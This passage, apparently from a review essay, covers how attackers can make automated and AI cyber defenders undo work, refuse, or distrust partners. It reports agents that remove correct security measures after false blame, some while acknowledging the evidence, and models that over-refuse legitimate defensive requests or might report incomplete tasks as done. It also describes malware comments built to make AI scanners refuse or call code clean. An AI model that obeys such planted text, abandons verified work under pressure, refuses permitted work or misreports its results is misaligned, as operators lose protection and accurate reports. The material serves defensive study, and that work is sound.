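| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |

DeepSeek followed decoys most often but usually abandoned them after about four steps. GPT-OSS spent about 14 steps on them and often failed to recover. Golinelli and colleagues infer that robustness depends more on abandoning decoys than on avoiding them. The comparison isn't conclusive, because an agent that is already struggling may be more likely to try a decoy.

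The study tests pure false evidence less well than its design suggests. The most harmful traps contained directions on where to look next, which are close to instructions. False confirmations did less harm, but the agents could use a checking service to find out at once whether a flag was correct. A defender investigating an intrusion has no such service, so a false confirmation might mislead it for longer.

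The effect sizes are also uncertain. Each success rate is based on five attempts, and the researchers selected the challenges with the best original results, so some decline was likely by chance alone. They did not add harmless text of similar length as a control. The agents also had no warning that the websites might contain traps.

The extra effort may matter more to a defender than the failures, because 20 wasted turns can give a thief enough time even if the defender eventually reaches the right answer.

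### Agents that undo correct work

An attacker can also plant false evidence about the defender itself. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when someone blames them for a problem they didn't cause. They wrote 365 tasks in six areas, including programming, server operations and financial transactions, and ran them on 14 recent models.

In every scored run, the work was correct before the accusation arrived. The agent had either just completed it or inherited it with records explaining it. The accusation described a problem but no remedy. The files contained good reasons to keep the work, but the fact that would have refuted the accusation was in an outside system the agent couldn't query. The right response was to change nothing and ask for the missing evidence.

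In one of several security tasks, the agent had blocked a range of internet addresses linked to login attempts using stolen passwords. A colleague then claimed that the addresses belonged to a business partner and that the block was endangering a deal. In another, the agent had quarantined two files that a scanner had flagged as malware, and a security manager pressed for their release, citing a supposed verdict from the scanner's vendor.

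The researchers measured damage by running a fixed series of ordinary events on whatever the agent left behind. A website task, for instance, ended with 60 attempts to connect securely. A run counted as damaging if any event failed. Agents damaged correct work in about 37% of all runs, and in about 34% of runs on tasks that invited them to weaken security. The rate ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.2%.

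Weaker models usually accepted the blame and then made the harmful change. Stronger models failed less often, but they had often recognised the evidence in favour of their work before they failed. This happened in about 59% of the damaging runs by both Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. In the website task, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement security certificate existed and that removing the current one would disable secure connections, then removed it anyway.

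Repeating an accusation sometimes worked without any new evidence. In one task, a service allowed 64 simultaneous connections because demand had reached about 60. A colleague claimed that a policy, which the agent couldn't read, limited the service to eight. Claude Opus 5 first refused to change the setting. When the colleague repeated the claim and named a section of the policy, Opus cut the limit to eight and rewrote the project's records to match. Under the same pressure, Claude Sonnet 5 left the setting alone. A defender makes the same mistake as Opus if it treats repeated conflicting readings from a faulty sensor as new evidence.

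### How close this comes to induced withdrawal

This experiment comes closest to induced withdrawal among those with planted text. In the log attacks, the defender misjudges an event or runs a command that the attacker chose. Here the agent takes a correct defensive measure, then reverses it because a false message has undermined its confidence in its work. The attacker doesn't have to specify the harmful action. If other defenders rely on the blocked addresses staying blocked, removing the block amounts to leaving the joint plan.

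The parallel with the coordination threshold is only partial, because these agents doubted themselves rather than their partners. They worked alone or with helpers they directed, so the study doesn't show what happens to a group when one member stops doing its part. Most of the tasks were also unrelated to defence.

Not every accusation needs an attacker. The researchers varied where the false blame came from, with clearly different results.

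| Source of the false blame | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| Direct message from a user or colleague | 46% |
| Forged document, such as a security notice | 43% |
| Misleading standing notes about the project | 54% |
| Unrelated fault that seemed to fit | 22% |
| Agent's own mistaken notes | 12% |

The last two cases can arise without an attacker. In one task involving the first, an old error log made it seem that a correctly rebuilt media index had caused a fault. In a task involving the second, the agent's notes raised the possibility that it had published a correction the wrong way round, although it hadn't. A colleague can also make a false accusation in good faith, and any withdrawal that follows is accidental.

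The table doesn't prove that an outside accuser is more dangerous than an agent's own confusion, because the sources appeared in different tasks and nobody pressured the agents that only reread their own notes. The high figure for project notes is still a concern, because a defender may read such notes every time it starts work. Some of these notes also included the claim that the agent was prone to the mistake in question, so an attacker who can edit them may be able to plant self-doubt long before making an accusation.

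The software used with a model also affects its behaviour. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27% of runs with Claude Code, a program that gives a model tools and manages its work, and in 43% with OpenCode, a similar program. Testing the model alone would therefore poorly predict how a finished defence system will behave.

Mao and colleagues tried three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, which together had damaged work in 41.9% of runs. The first was a written rule that the agent must find new, checkable evidence in its files before undoing verified work. It reduced the rate to 13.2%. The second made the software block destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the request again, which reduced the rate to 11.9%. The third applied this block only when a monitor detected that the agent was accepting false blame or neglecting evidence, and the rate fell to 10.8%.

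Every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that never changed anything would have scored perfectly. On a real network, that agent would also keep a faulty firewall rule after a justified complaint. The remedies would need a second test with true accusations to show how many necessary repairs they prevent. An attacker who can plant a convincing file may be able to supply the "new evidence" the remedies require, and one who has taken over a user's account can confirm the request a second time.

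## Making a defender stop by setting off its own safeguards

The agents that Mao and colleagues tested undid good work because they accepted false blame. An attacker can also stop a defender by triggering rules that its designers added to limit harm. Such a rule might make the defender refuse forbidden content, give up when evidence runs out, block an attacking address or disconnect an infected computer. Each rule is triggered by a signal, so an outsider who can produce that signal can choose when the rule takes effect.

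These responses differ in who bears the loss.

| Response | What the defender does | Who loses what |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to process material that its safety rules forbid | The operator gets no analysis of the material |
| Abstention | Investigates, then reports too little evidence for a verdict | The operator gets no verdict and must investigate by other means |
| Blocking | Rejects traffic from another party | The blocked party loses access, and the defender loses what that party would have sent |
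| Self-isolation | Cuts its own connections | The computer's users lose the network, and its partners lose its help |

An attacker who provokes a defender into refusing or abstaining usually wants to get something malicious past it, but one who provokes blocking or self-isolation may want the loss of service itself.

### Blocking a forged address

An intrusion prevention system that blocks the apparent source of each attack will cut off a partner if an attacker forges the partner's address. The block usually expires, but the attacker can renew it. If each block lasts ten minutes, 144 packets a day are enough to keep the partner's alerts out permanently. This would end joint action in a group that needs all its members.

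Operators can exempt important addresses from blocking, but an attacker can then forge or take over an exempt address. Operators can also block only senders with an established connection, much as Snort handles alert floods, but the system then won't block the source of an attack that needs only one packet.

Automatic address blocking is still in use. For example, Microsoft added a feature to Defender that blocks the addresses of suspicious computers Defender doesn't manage. Because Defender combines signals from many sources before acting, a single forged packet should be less effective against it.

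### Allergy attacks

In the early 2000s, new worms spread faster than people could analyse them, so researchers built systems that wrote their own signatures. These systems collected suspicious traffic, looked for a sequence of bytes that the samples shared, and blocked all traffic containing it.

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how an attacker can make systems that generate attack signatures automatically block normal traffic. The attacker sends suspicious-looking traffic that contains a sequence common in legitimate requests, such as the address of a company's login page. The system makes that sequence a signature and blocks everyone who tries to log in. The attack is named after allergies, in which the immune system attacks something harmless. *Paper 4* (2007), a reader's summary, attributes the weakness partly to systems that use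 one method to detect an attack and another to write the signature, which leaves the part that writes the signature with no information about why the traffic was suspicious.

One remedy is to test each new signature on a sample of normal traffic and discard it if it matches. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok present two more advanced attacks that this test can't stop when traffic has certain characteristics, which are common in real traffic. Such a test could fail, for example, if its sample is out of date. A sample recorded last month doesn't contain a page that a company publishes today, so a signature that blocks the page would pass.

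A forged source address cuts off one sender, usually for a limited time, while a bad signature can cut off every visitor to a page until someone removes the signature. Defenders that share signatures would also pass the bad one on to each other.

### Automatic isolation and locked accounts

Modern endpoint tools require stronger evidence than one packet, but an intruder may be able to supply it. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, describes attackers who deliberately trigger automatic containment so that the defence locks out its own organisation. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez built a test network with 18 users and imitated an intruder working through multiple accounts. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the local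 domain administrator's, which made the domain inaccessible.

The test doesn't show that an attacker could isolate every computer in the same way, because Microsoft lists disabling a user and isolating a device as separate actions. CSO Online nevertheless presents it as a risk of Defender's new device isolation. The test also isn't a clear case of deception. If the intruder really controls an account, disabling it is a correct response, and the damage comes from doing so 18 times.

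This also means that Microsoft's 99% precision threshold can't guarantee that people can keep working. If an intruder uses 18 accounts and Defender disables all 18, every verdict is correct and its precision is 100%, but the legitimate users of those accounts are locked out.

Enriquez also describes a real incident from spring 2025, in which a user entered a password on a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several computers. The security analysts didn't realise Defender had imposed the restrictions, so they took them as a sign that the intruder was spreading and called in senior management. Defender's response had misled the analysts without any forgery by the attacker.

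Microsoft documents several safeguards besides the time limit on isolation. It tests new detectors in audit mode before releasing them widely, and staff can undo every automatic action. Isolation can leave chosen services connected. Isolation applies only to workstations, and trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* notes that servers and domain controllers (the machines that check logins) are out of scope. Defender can still "contain" a server by blocking communication with it. For critical machines, it blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic, so that most of their functions continue.

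Customers can also exempt accounts, devices and addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this because it weakens protection. An exempt administrator could have reopened the domain in Enriquez's test, but an intruder who stole that administrator's password would have faced no automatic response. None of these safeguards limits how many accounts Defender may disable in one incident. Enriquez recommends system-wide limits and extra protection for privileged accounts. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper and told CSO Online that customers should keep the feature on, because a few more minutes of access can let an intruder do serious damage.

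### Forbidden text in the Hades malware

Language models gave attackers a new safeguard to set off, because they refuse to produce forbidden content such as help with building weapons. Companies use these models to check software for malware, so a model may receive a file that an attacker wrote to make the model refuse.

In June 2026, a campaign called Hades put malware into packages on the Python Package Index, a public library of Python code. The Hacker News (2026) counted 37 infected files across 19 packages in the first wave. The malware stole developers' passwords and access keys and used them to spread. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reported another 23 infected releases shortly afterwards.

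The main malicious file began with a long comment, followed by the disguised code. Programming languages ignore comments, so the text did not change what the malware did, but a language model reading the whole file would read it too. Socket found fake system instructions in the comment, along with the kind of content that models refuse to discuss. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, describes that content as text about nuclear and biological weapons.

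Researchers disagree about the comment's purpose. Socket believes the attackers wanted the model to refuse before it reached the malicious code. StepSecurity, another security company, reports that the comment contained instructions to ignore the code and classify the package as clean. The comment may have served both purposes, since Socket found instructions as well as forbidden content. If the scanning software treats a refusal as a pass, either response from the model lets the package through.

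The older method is to ask the defending model for a clean verdict. In 2025, Check Point Research found malware containing instructions for a model to report that it had detected nothing. A model can recognise such a request as suspicious and carry on. A refusal may be harder to avoid, because the filter that causes it may not consider why the forbidden text is there.

The files are good evidence of what the attackers intended, but they don't show that it worked. Socket writes that the comment can cause refusals or confusion in "weak pipelines", but names no scanner in use that failed. In *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, Endor Labs says it quarantined six of the packages within 30 minutes of their publication. It also points out that the attackers uploaded them with an unusual tool, a warning sign that a comment inside the file could not hide.

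Socket also reports that its own AI scanner detected one of the infected packages. That package did not contain the file with the comment, so the detection doesn't show that the scanner still works when it reads forbidden text.

### Models that refused and models that finished

In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026), a researcher at the software company JFrog, tested whether such text stops a model. He took a sample from the related Shai-Hulud campaign that opened with text resembling classified documents about weapons, and gave it to several models through chat websites, programming interfaces, a coding agent and a local installation.

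| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude | Blocked in every setting |
| Gemini, through its programming interface | Blocked |
| Gemini, in its chat website | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Found the malware and the planted text |

Anyone choosing a scanner based on a quick trial of Gemini's chat website would have missed the problem, because automated scanners normally use the programming interface. In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin to describe the suspicious code before a filter replaced its answer with a refusal. The model could do the analysis, but the operator would not have received it.

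Cohen tested a single file, and the article gives neither the model versions nor the number of attempts, so the results aren't enough to rank the models. He expects the results to change as companies adjust their filters, but they show that the method could work against some models in mid-2026. Whether it would get malware past a real scanner depends on how the scanning software handles a model's refusal.

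Companies can remove some triggers. Anthropic published a fixed text that made its Claude models refuse, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* (Frichette) reports that malware had used this text and that Anthropic had disabled the trigger by May 2026. Removing one test text is much easier than training a filter to distinguish harmless passages about weapons from harmful ones.

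ESET, a security company, found a similar trick in an attack on a target in Ukraine and named it GuardBreaker. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had put a request for help building a nuclear weapon into a comment in a script that installs a program for fetching further malware. In other recent attacks, the group had checked for well-known analysis tools, which suggests that it now regards language models as one more tool to evade. ESET, like Socket, presents no evidence that the comment stopped a scanner at the target.

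### Reassuring comments and large files

Cloudflare (2026) measured the effect of comments on a larger scale, though its comments were meant to reassure the model. In March 2026, the company found a script on its hosting service with thousands of lines assuring AI reviewers, in several languages, that the code was harmless. It then scattered similar comments through 100 scripts it had confirmed as malicious or abusive. Seven models judged the scripts over 18,400 calls. Cloudflare doesn't name the models, but divides them into expensive "frontier" models and cheaper ones.

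| Model | Detected without comments | With 20 comments | With 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Adding 20 comments clearly lowered detection for only one model, which had been the best of the seven. The average detection rate was 68% without comments, 67% with 20 and 75% with 1,000, so flooding a script with reassuring comments mostly raised detection. The test included no harmless scripts, so a model that flagged every heavily commented file would have scored better while becoming less useful.

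Cloudflare also concludes that comments work best when they make up less than 1% of a file, because detection then fell to 53%, from 67% for unaltered scripts. File size could explain this drop. Comments are a tiny share mainly in large files, and Cloudflare found that scripts over 100 kilobytes had an average detection rate of about 51% even without comments. For scripts over 3 megabytes, the rate was 17.6% without comments and 12.3% with 20 comments. Hiding malicious code in a mass of ordinary code was therefore far more effective than describing it as safe.

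The result closest to withdrawal came with 1,000 comments, when two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. Cloudflare warns that software expecting a verdict in a fixed format might then fail to block the script. It tracked how often the models responded this way but doesn't publish the rate, so the size of the risk is unclear.

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a model reads the code. This would also have removed the text in Hades and GuardBreaker. An attacker could instead put the text in code that looks functional, such as a message the program never displays.

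### Refusals of legitimate work

Models also refuse security work when nobody is trying to trigger a refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Of the three 2024 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%.

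The models most often refused work that an automated defender would need to do. They refused 43.8% of requests about securing a system's settings, 34.3% about analysing malware and 18.9% about responding to an incident, but none about analysing logs. The wording of requests also affected how often the models refused.

| Feature of the request | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
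| Attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Claim of authorisation, such as "blue team" | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claim of authorisation, when attack vocabulary is also present | 50.0% | 28.7% |

The researchers suggest that models have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because people often invent them to get around safety rules. Removing the claims from the same requests lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. But the samples are small. Going by the published rates, about 140 requests claimed authorisation, so the drop amounts to about 11 refusals. Only about ten requests combined a claim of authorisation with attack vocabulary, so the 50% refusal rate for that group represents about five refusals.

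The labels are also rough, because a program identified refusals by looking for typical phrases. In a check of 200 responses, it counted 50% as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%. Campbell and colleagues therefore treat their refusal rates as upper bounds. Some requests may also have been less clearly defensive than they assume. In one example, a student wanted a program to try default passwords on every web application in a network. Caution might be reasonable there even if the student had permission.

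These refusals are accidental, but an attacker can benefit from them. A person whose request fails can reword it or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated agent may instead fail silently and report the task as complete while the system remains exposed. Such an agent's instructions will probably also include a statement that it has authority to analyse threats, which may make refusals more likely.

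An attacker might also be able to cause more refusals, because whoever writes a piece of malware chooses the names and messages inside it, and a defender may have to quote them in a request. Campbell and colleagues did not test this, as all the wording came from the defenders. Their results suggest that ordinary requests about logs are safe from refusal, but they did not test logs into which an attacker had written instructions or forbidden text.

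### When no answer arrives

The usual reply to Hades is that conventional detection still works. Socket notes that forbidden text does not affect pattern matching, decoding or monitoring of a program's behaviour. According to The Hacker News, a related attack on GPT Pilot, a programming tool, failed because the project's automatic formatting check twice rejected the malicious file for breaking style rules.

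This reply is correct about the forbidden text, but the defence still needs the model. Cohen points out that companies use models because fixed rules are bad at interpreting disguised code. If a refusal leaves only the fixed rules, the attacker has removed the part of the defence that was best at interpreting such code. The Hades attackers also tried to evade conventional checks. In some packages, they moved the malware's trigger into compiled code, where a review of the Python source would miss it.

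A second reply is that the refusal is itself a warning. ESET and Cohen both recommend further checks whenever a model fails to answer. A missing answer is weaker evidence of an attack the more often models fail on harmless files. Suppose a scanner checks 100,000 packages, 100 of them malicious. If forbidden text stops the model on 90 of the malicious packages, and the model also fails on 1% of the harmless ones, 1,089 packages receive no answer. About 8% of those are malicious, compared with 0.1% of all packages.

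If the scanner passed all 1,089 packages, it would admit 90 of the 100 malicious ones. If it blocked them all, it would also stop 999 harmless ones. Blocking them would also give attackers a new version of the forged source address attack, because someone could contribute a comment about weapons to a harmless project and the scanner would then block the project's next security update.

It is better to send these packages to other automatic checks, and to a person if doubt remains. This works as long as the later checks can keep up. ESET expects attackers to exploit that limit too, by steering AI agents towards actions that require human approval and taking advantage of the delay.

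## Making defenders distrust one another

A scanner that refuses or stalls may also lose the trust of its partners. Many groups of defenders give little or no weight to members with low trust scores. This protects the group against a member that an intruder controls, but it also lets an attacker remove an honest member by lowering its score, without breaking into it.

### How intrusion detectors score one another

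*A Distributed Sequential Algorithm for Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks* (Zhu, Fung and colleagues, 2010) describes a network in which each detector regularly sends its partners test messages. The detector uses their answers to estimate how often each partner detects a real attack and how often it raises a false alarm, giving more weight to recent answers. When the detector is unsure about an alert, it asks its partners one at a time until it has enough evidence to decide.

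A partner's alarm multiplies the odds of a real attack by the partner's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate. If the rates are 90% and 10%, the odds rise ninefold. If they are 60% and 40%, the odds rise by half, and if they are equal, the alarm changes nothing. A partner with a worsening record therefore loses influence gradually. The calculation treats partners' judgements as independent, so alarms from two colluding partners would count as separate evidence.

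Other designs have a cut-off. In *On Blockchain Architectures for Trust-based Collaborative Intrusion Detection* (Kolokotronis, Brotsis and colleagues, 2019), detectors send each other challenges that look like real alerts and compare the answers with the expected ones. After each challenge, the detector updates its satisfaction with the partner:

new satisfaction = (1 − λ) × latest answer + λ × old satisfaction

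The latest answer receives a score between 0 and 1, and λ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much past answers count. A partner may answer "unsure", but frequent "unsure" answers pull its credibility back towards the score that newcomers receive. If its credibility falls below a threshold, its information gets no weight. Above the threshold, the information's weight is proportional to the partner's credibility.

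Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and a detector, which always gives itself a credibility of 1, rates three partners at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.76. The last partner has 22% of the total weight, but loses all of it if its credibility falls to 0.74. If newcomers start below the threshold, a partner that honestly answers "unsure" to every challenge ends up excluded too.

### False complaints, on-off behaviour and false identities

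Trust scores can also include what other members report. One simple formula is

trust = (good reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

which gives a member with no record a score of 0.5. Kolokotronis and colleagues use the same formula to score outside internet addresses, counting normal packets instead of good reports.

In a bad-mouthing attack, a member makes false complaints about an honest one. An honest partner with eighteen good reports and two bad ones has a trust score of 19/22, or 0.86. If a rule excludes members below 0.75, four false complaints are enough to remove this partner, because they lower its score to 19/26, or 0.73. Three would leave the score at 0.76. The number of complaints needed depends on the length of the partner's record.

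| Partner's record | Trust score | False complaints needed to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 good, 1 bad | 0.83 | 2 |
| 18 good, 2 bad | 0.86 | 4 |
| 180 good, 20 bad | 0.90 | 40 |

A long record of good reports protects an honest member, but also one that later turns against the group. After 180 good reports, a member can receive 59 bad ones before the 60th excludes it.

Giving recent behaviour more weight shortens this period but helps a member that alternates between good and bad behaviour (on-off behaviour). If λ is 0.9 in the satisfaction formula and the detector scores every answer, a partner that starts with a perfect score can give a false answer every fifth time without its score ever dropping below 0.75. The four good answers in between raise it again.

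An attacker can also enrol several false identities. Even if the group accepts only one complaint from each member, five false identities can make five complaints. If newcomers start with a score above the exclusion threshold, false identities have influence as soon as they join, and an excluded traitor can return under a new name. If newcomers start below the threshold, honest ones have no influence until they have passed some tests.

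In the design by Kolokotronis and colleagues, each detector rates its partners only by their answers to its own test challenges, so a third member can't lower a rating with false complaints. But the detectors do share their scores for outside addresses, and a single detector that shares false scores can have a surprisingly large effect.

Suppose five equally credible members share scores, λ is again 0.9, and four of them keep measuring an innocent address at 0.95. The fifth always reports zero. The first round of averaging lowers the score to 0.76. Each honest member then adopts the average as its own score, so the false zero counts again in the next round. The score falls to 0.45 after four rounds and eventually settles near 0.27. If the group blocks addresses at 0.5 or below, it will block this one, which might belong to a partner organisation. The liar keeps its credibility as long as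 it answers challenges correctly. However, members must publish evidence for their scores on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, so the others could expose the liar by checking that evidence.

### Honest machines that answer too slowly

In an older example from distributed computing, the attacker doesn't need to make complaints. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) warned about earlier systems, such as Rampart and SecureRing, that had to exclude suspected members to keep working. An attacker could delay honest machines, or the messages between them, until the group marked those machines as faulty and expelled them. Castro and Liskov considered this generally easier than taking control of an honest machine.

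Expelling honest members is dangerous because a group can guarantee correct results only if fewer than a third of its members are Byzantine. A group of seven can tolerate two. Suppose an attacker controls one of the seven machines, which behaves normally, and delays four honest ones until the group expels them. The attacker then controls one of the three remaining machines, so the group can no longer guarantee correct results. In a group of four where the attacker controls one machine, a single wrongful expulsion has the same effect.

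Waiting longer before suspecting a machine reduces such mistakes, but it also prolongs the wait for machines that really have failed. Castro and Liskov's protocol never needs to expel a member. It can replace a slow leader, but the old leader stays in the group. Long delays can still stall the protocol, but they can't make it produce wrong results.

This closely matches induced withdrawal, because the attacker creates a misleading observation (silence) and the group responds by excluding an honest partner. The paper's argument rests on how protocols work, however, and it does not measure how often such attacks succeed. A trust score that penalises missing or late answers has the same weakness. An attacker who slows a partner's connection could lower that partner's score even if all its answers are correct.

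### Losing trust without losing membership

Some designs lower a member's influence but never remove it. Dey, Hassan and colleagues (*Adversary-as-Agents*, 2026) simulated such a group to find out how much corruption it could withstand. Sixty network entities, each linked to 16 others, had to agree on a number, which could represent a decision about sharing resources. At each step, an entity sorted its own value and those of its neighbours, discarded the three highest and the three lowest, and averaged the rest, giving more weight to neighbours it trusted more.

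The entity then updates its trust in each neighbour:

new trust = old trust × (1 − η tanh(d))

Here d is the difference between the neighbour's value and the entity's new value, and η sets how quickly trust falls. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as d grows. With η at 0.3, the setting used in the main tests, a neighbour that differs by 1 at every step keeps 27% of its original trust after five steps, while one that differs by 0.1 keeps 86%. Trust never falls below a small minimum, so a temporary disagreement never permanently excludes a neighbour.

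The minimum keeps a neighbour from being excluded, but the neighbour can't regain lost trust because the rule never raises it. If an attacker distorted an honest neighbour's messages for five steps and then stopped, the neighbour would still have only 27% of its original trust. Dey and colleagues did not test this kind of attack. They corrupted randomly chosen entities, which sent false values themselves.

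When 10% of the entities were corrupted, the disagreement among the honest ones shrank by about 5% per step. The model predicted a breakdown at about 17.5%, and at 22% the honest entities no longer reached agreement. This is partly because each entity discards only the three highest and three lowest values, while its average number of corrupted neighbours rises from 2.8 at the predicted limit to 3.5 at 22%. Beyond the limit, extreme false values increasingly enter the average.

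The speed at which trust fell also mattered. The group did best with η at about 0.33, and the researchers report that it could tolerate no corrupted entities if trust fell far too slowly or far too quickly. The result for slow-falling trust is hard to reconcile with another of their tests, in which a defence that discarded extreme values but kept no trust scores still withstood some corruption.

After they had fitted two constants, their predicted limits closely matched the simulated ones in 28 configurations. But their mathematical proof of agreement doesn't cover the main simulation. For 60 entities with these settings, the proof requires some entities to have at least 29 neighbours, but each had only 16. The evidence for the 17.5% limit therefore comes from one simulator.

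No entity withdrew or excluded another in these tests. Members lost influence, and beyond the limit the honest ones failed to agree because false values had entered their averages. The paper doesn't report how much trust honest entities lost in one another, which would measure induced distrust most directly.

### Choosing the message, the victim and the moment

An attacker who wants to stay hidden can alter only a few messages, so it must choose them well. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, AAMAS 2026) studies this choice in teams of agents that learned to communicate through reinforcement learning. The attacker targets one agent at a time, knows that agent's inner workings, and alters messages on their way to it.

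The attacker calculates how sensitive the attack's objective is to small changes in each message the victim receives, and picks the few messages with the highest sensitivity. It then chooses the agent whose picked messages have the highest total sensitivity, and attacks only when that total exceeds a set threshold.

The researchers also changed the attack's objective. Earlier attacks pushed the victim towards any action other than the one it had planned, but the new action might be just as good. One of their alternatives pushes the victim towards the action it rates worst. Because that may be hard to achieve, another favours all actions in proportion to how much worse the victim rates them.

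The attack was tested in five simulated environments (a navigation task, two predator-and-prey games and two traffic junctions) with two methods of communication. It was the most effective attack in half of the 30 scenarios, where it outperformed the baseline attacks by an average of 42%. Other attacks did better in some of the rest. In almost every scenario, choosing messages by sensitivity worked at least about as well as choosing them at random.

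Some teams earned more reward under attack than without it. Standen and colleagues infer that these teams were not well trained. The attack uses the victim's own ratings to find harmful actions, so it is weaker against such teams. It is a worst case because the attacker has complete knowledge of the victim.

These victims made poor decisions based on false information, but they had no trust scores and no way to exclude a partner or leave the team. The researchers measured only lost reward. In a team with trust scores, an altered message could do further damage, because the victim might blame the honest partner that sent the original. Under the 0.75 rule, one more complaint would exclude a partner whose score has already fallen to 0.76, so an attacker who could see the scores would know whom to target and when.

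### One false position in a team of language models

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) tested the effect of false reports from inside a team. Four simulated defenders had 40 seconds to keep two or four intruders out of a protected area. A breach occurred if any intruder got in. Language models chose each defender's task, such as pursuing an intruder or searching for one, while conventional software controlled its movements.

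The researchers compared three kinds of team. In the commander team, one defender's model assigned every task. In the consensus team, defenders bid for tasks and an auction settled conflicts. In the independent team, each defender took the task it rated highest, even if a partner had chosen it too. All the models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model.

In the attack, one defender misreported the position of one intruder by 10 units in an arena 100 units wide. The false reports gave the correct speed and time, and the attack never targeted the commander's own reports. The other defenders kept whichever report was most recent, or the first to arrive if two were equally recent. They kept no trust scores and didn't check whether reports agreed. Each team played 60 episodes with honest reports and 60 with false ones.

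| Team | Breaches with honest reports | Breaches with false reports | Episodes with a pursuit based on a false position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | 15 | 22 | 30 |
| Consensus | 9 | 12 | 24 |
| Independent | 14 | 16 | 41 |

The breach rate rose by 12, 5 and 3 percentage points respectively. All three increases are compatible with no effect, since the 95% confidence intervals run from −4 to 27, −6 to 16 and −14 to 21. Ullah and colleagues conclude that the auction made the team less sensitive to false data. The results don't establish this, because the smallest increase was in the independent team, which had no auction.

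The clearest sign of harm came from the commander team's episodes with two intruders, where breaches rose from 1 to 6 out of 30 and the confidence interval for the increase excludes zero. With four intruders, breaches rose only from 14 to 16. Because the researchers compared many subgroups, one such result could easily be chance. The misreported intruder was responsible for only 7 of the commander team's 22 breaches, although chasing its false position may have let others through.

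A stronger model seemed to cope better. With GPT-6.1 Sol as commander, the team suffered 8 breaches in 60 episodes when reports were honest and 4 when they were false, even though the commander accepted a false report in 41 episodes.

The false reports clearly influenced the defenders' decisions, and defenders sometimes pursued an intruder where it wasn't, but no defender withdrew from coordination and no team excluded the sender. As in the stag-hunt experiments with corrupted reports, false information influenced a group's decisions, but here the defenders had no rule for deciding that a partner was unreliable.

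### When the partner really is compromised

Defenders are right to exclude some partners. In simulations by Dey and colleagues, the full defence still delivered 99% of its normal service with 16% of the network under attack, while the version without trust scores failed earlier. So reducing the influence of members that were actually corrupted seems to have helped.

The trust score alone can't distinguish this case from bad-mouthing, because five complaints lower a score of 0.86 to 0.70 whether they are true or false. A stricter standard of proof protects traitors as well as honest partners. If the group excluded members below 0.60 instead of 0.75, removing this partner would take ten complaints instead of four. At one complaint a day, a real traitor would stay six days longer.

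Whether to exclude a partner also depends on what each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the partner is compromised, L the loss from keeping a compromised partner, and G the loss from removing an honest one. Excluding the partner is better when

pL > (1 − p)G

In the earlier example, p was about 15% after the partner's report disagreed once with the defender's own. Excluding the partner is then justified only if keeping a traitor would do more than about 5.7 times as much harm as losing an honest partner. After a second independent disagreement, p was about 77%, and exclusion is justified even if keeping a traitor would do only a third as much harm as losing an honest partner.

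A partner that can shut down the whole network may meet the first condition, while one that only contributes alerts probably doesn't. An attacker can influence G as well as p. If the attacker has already disabled two members of a small group, losing another honest member does more harm, so a complaint that was worth acting on before those losses may no longer be.

Removing a partner from all coordination can be a mistake even when the accusation against it is true. In the perimeter game, the compromised defender gave false reports of one intruder's position but otherwise carried out its tasks normally. Intercepting an intruder disables the defender that does it, so three defenders can destroy at most three of four intruders. Expelling the compromised defender would have stopped the false reports, but the team would have lost a working interceptor. The team would have done better to ignore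 that defender's reports about the one intruder and still send it on pursuits. This would not work if the attacker also controlled the defender's movements, and the team could not tell from the false reports alone whether it did.

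## Defences: checking the evidence and limiting withdrawal

A team that can check a report against other evidence can reject a suspect partner's report without expelling the partner. Other defences protect the group's decisions, its members' trust in one another, and the choice a defender makes once it no longer trusts the others. Each defence also gives an attacker something new to exploit.

### Signed messages

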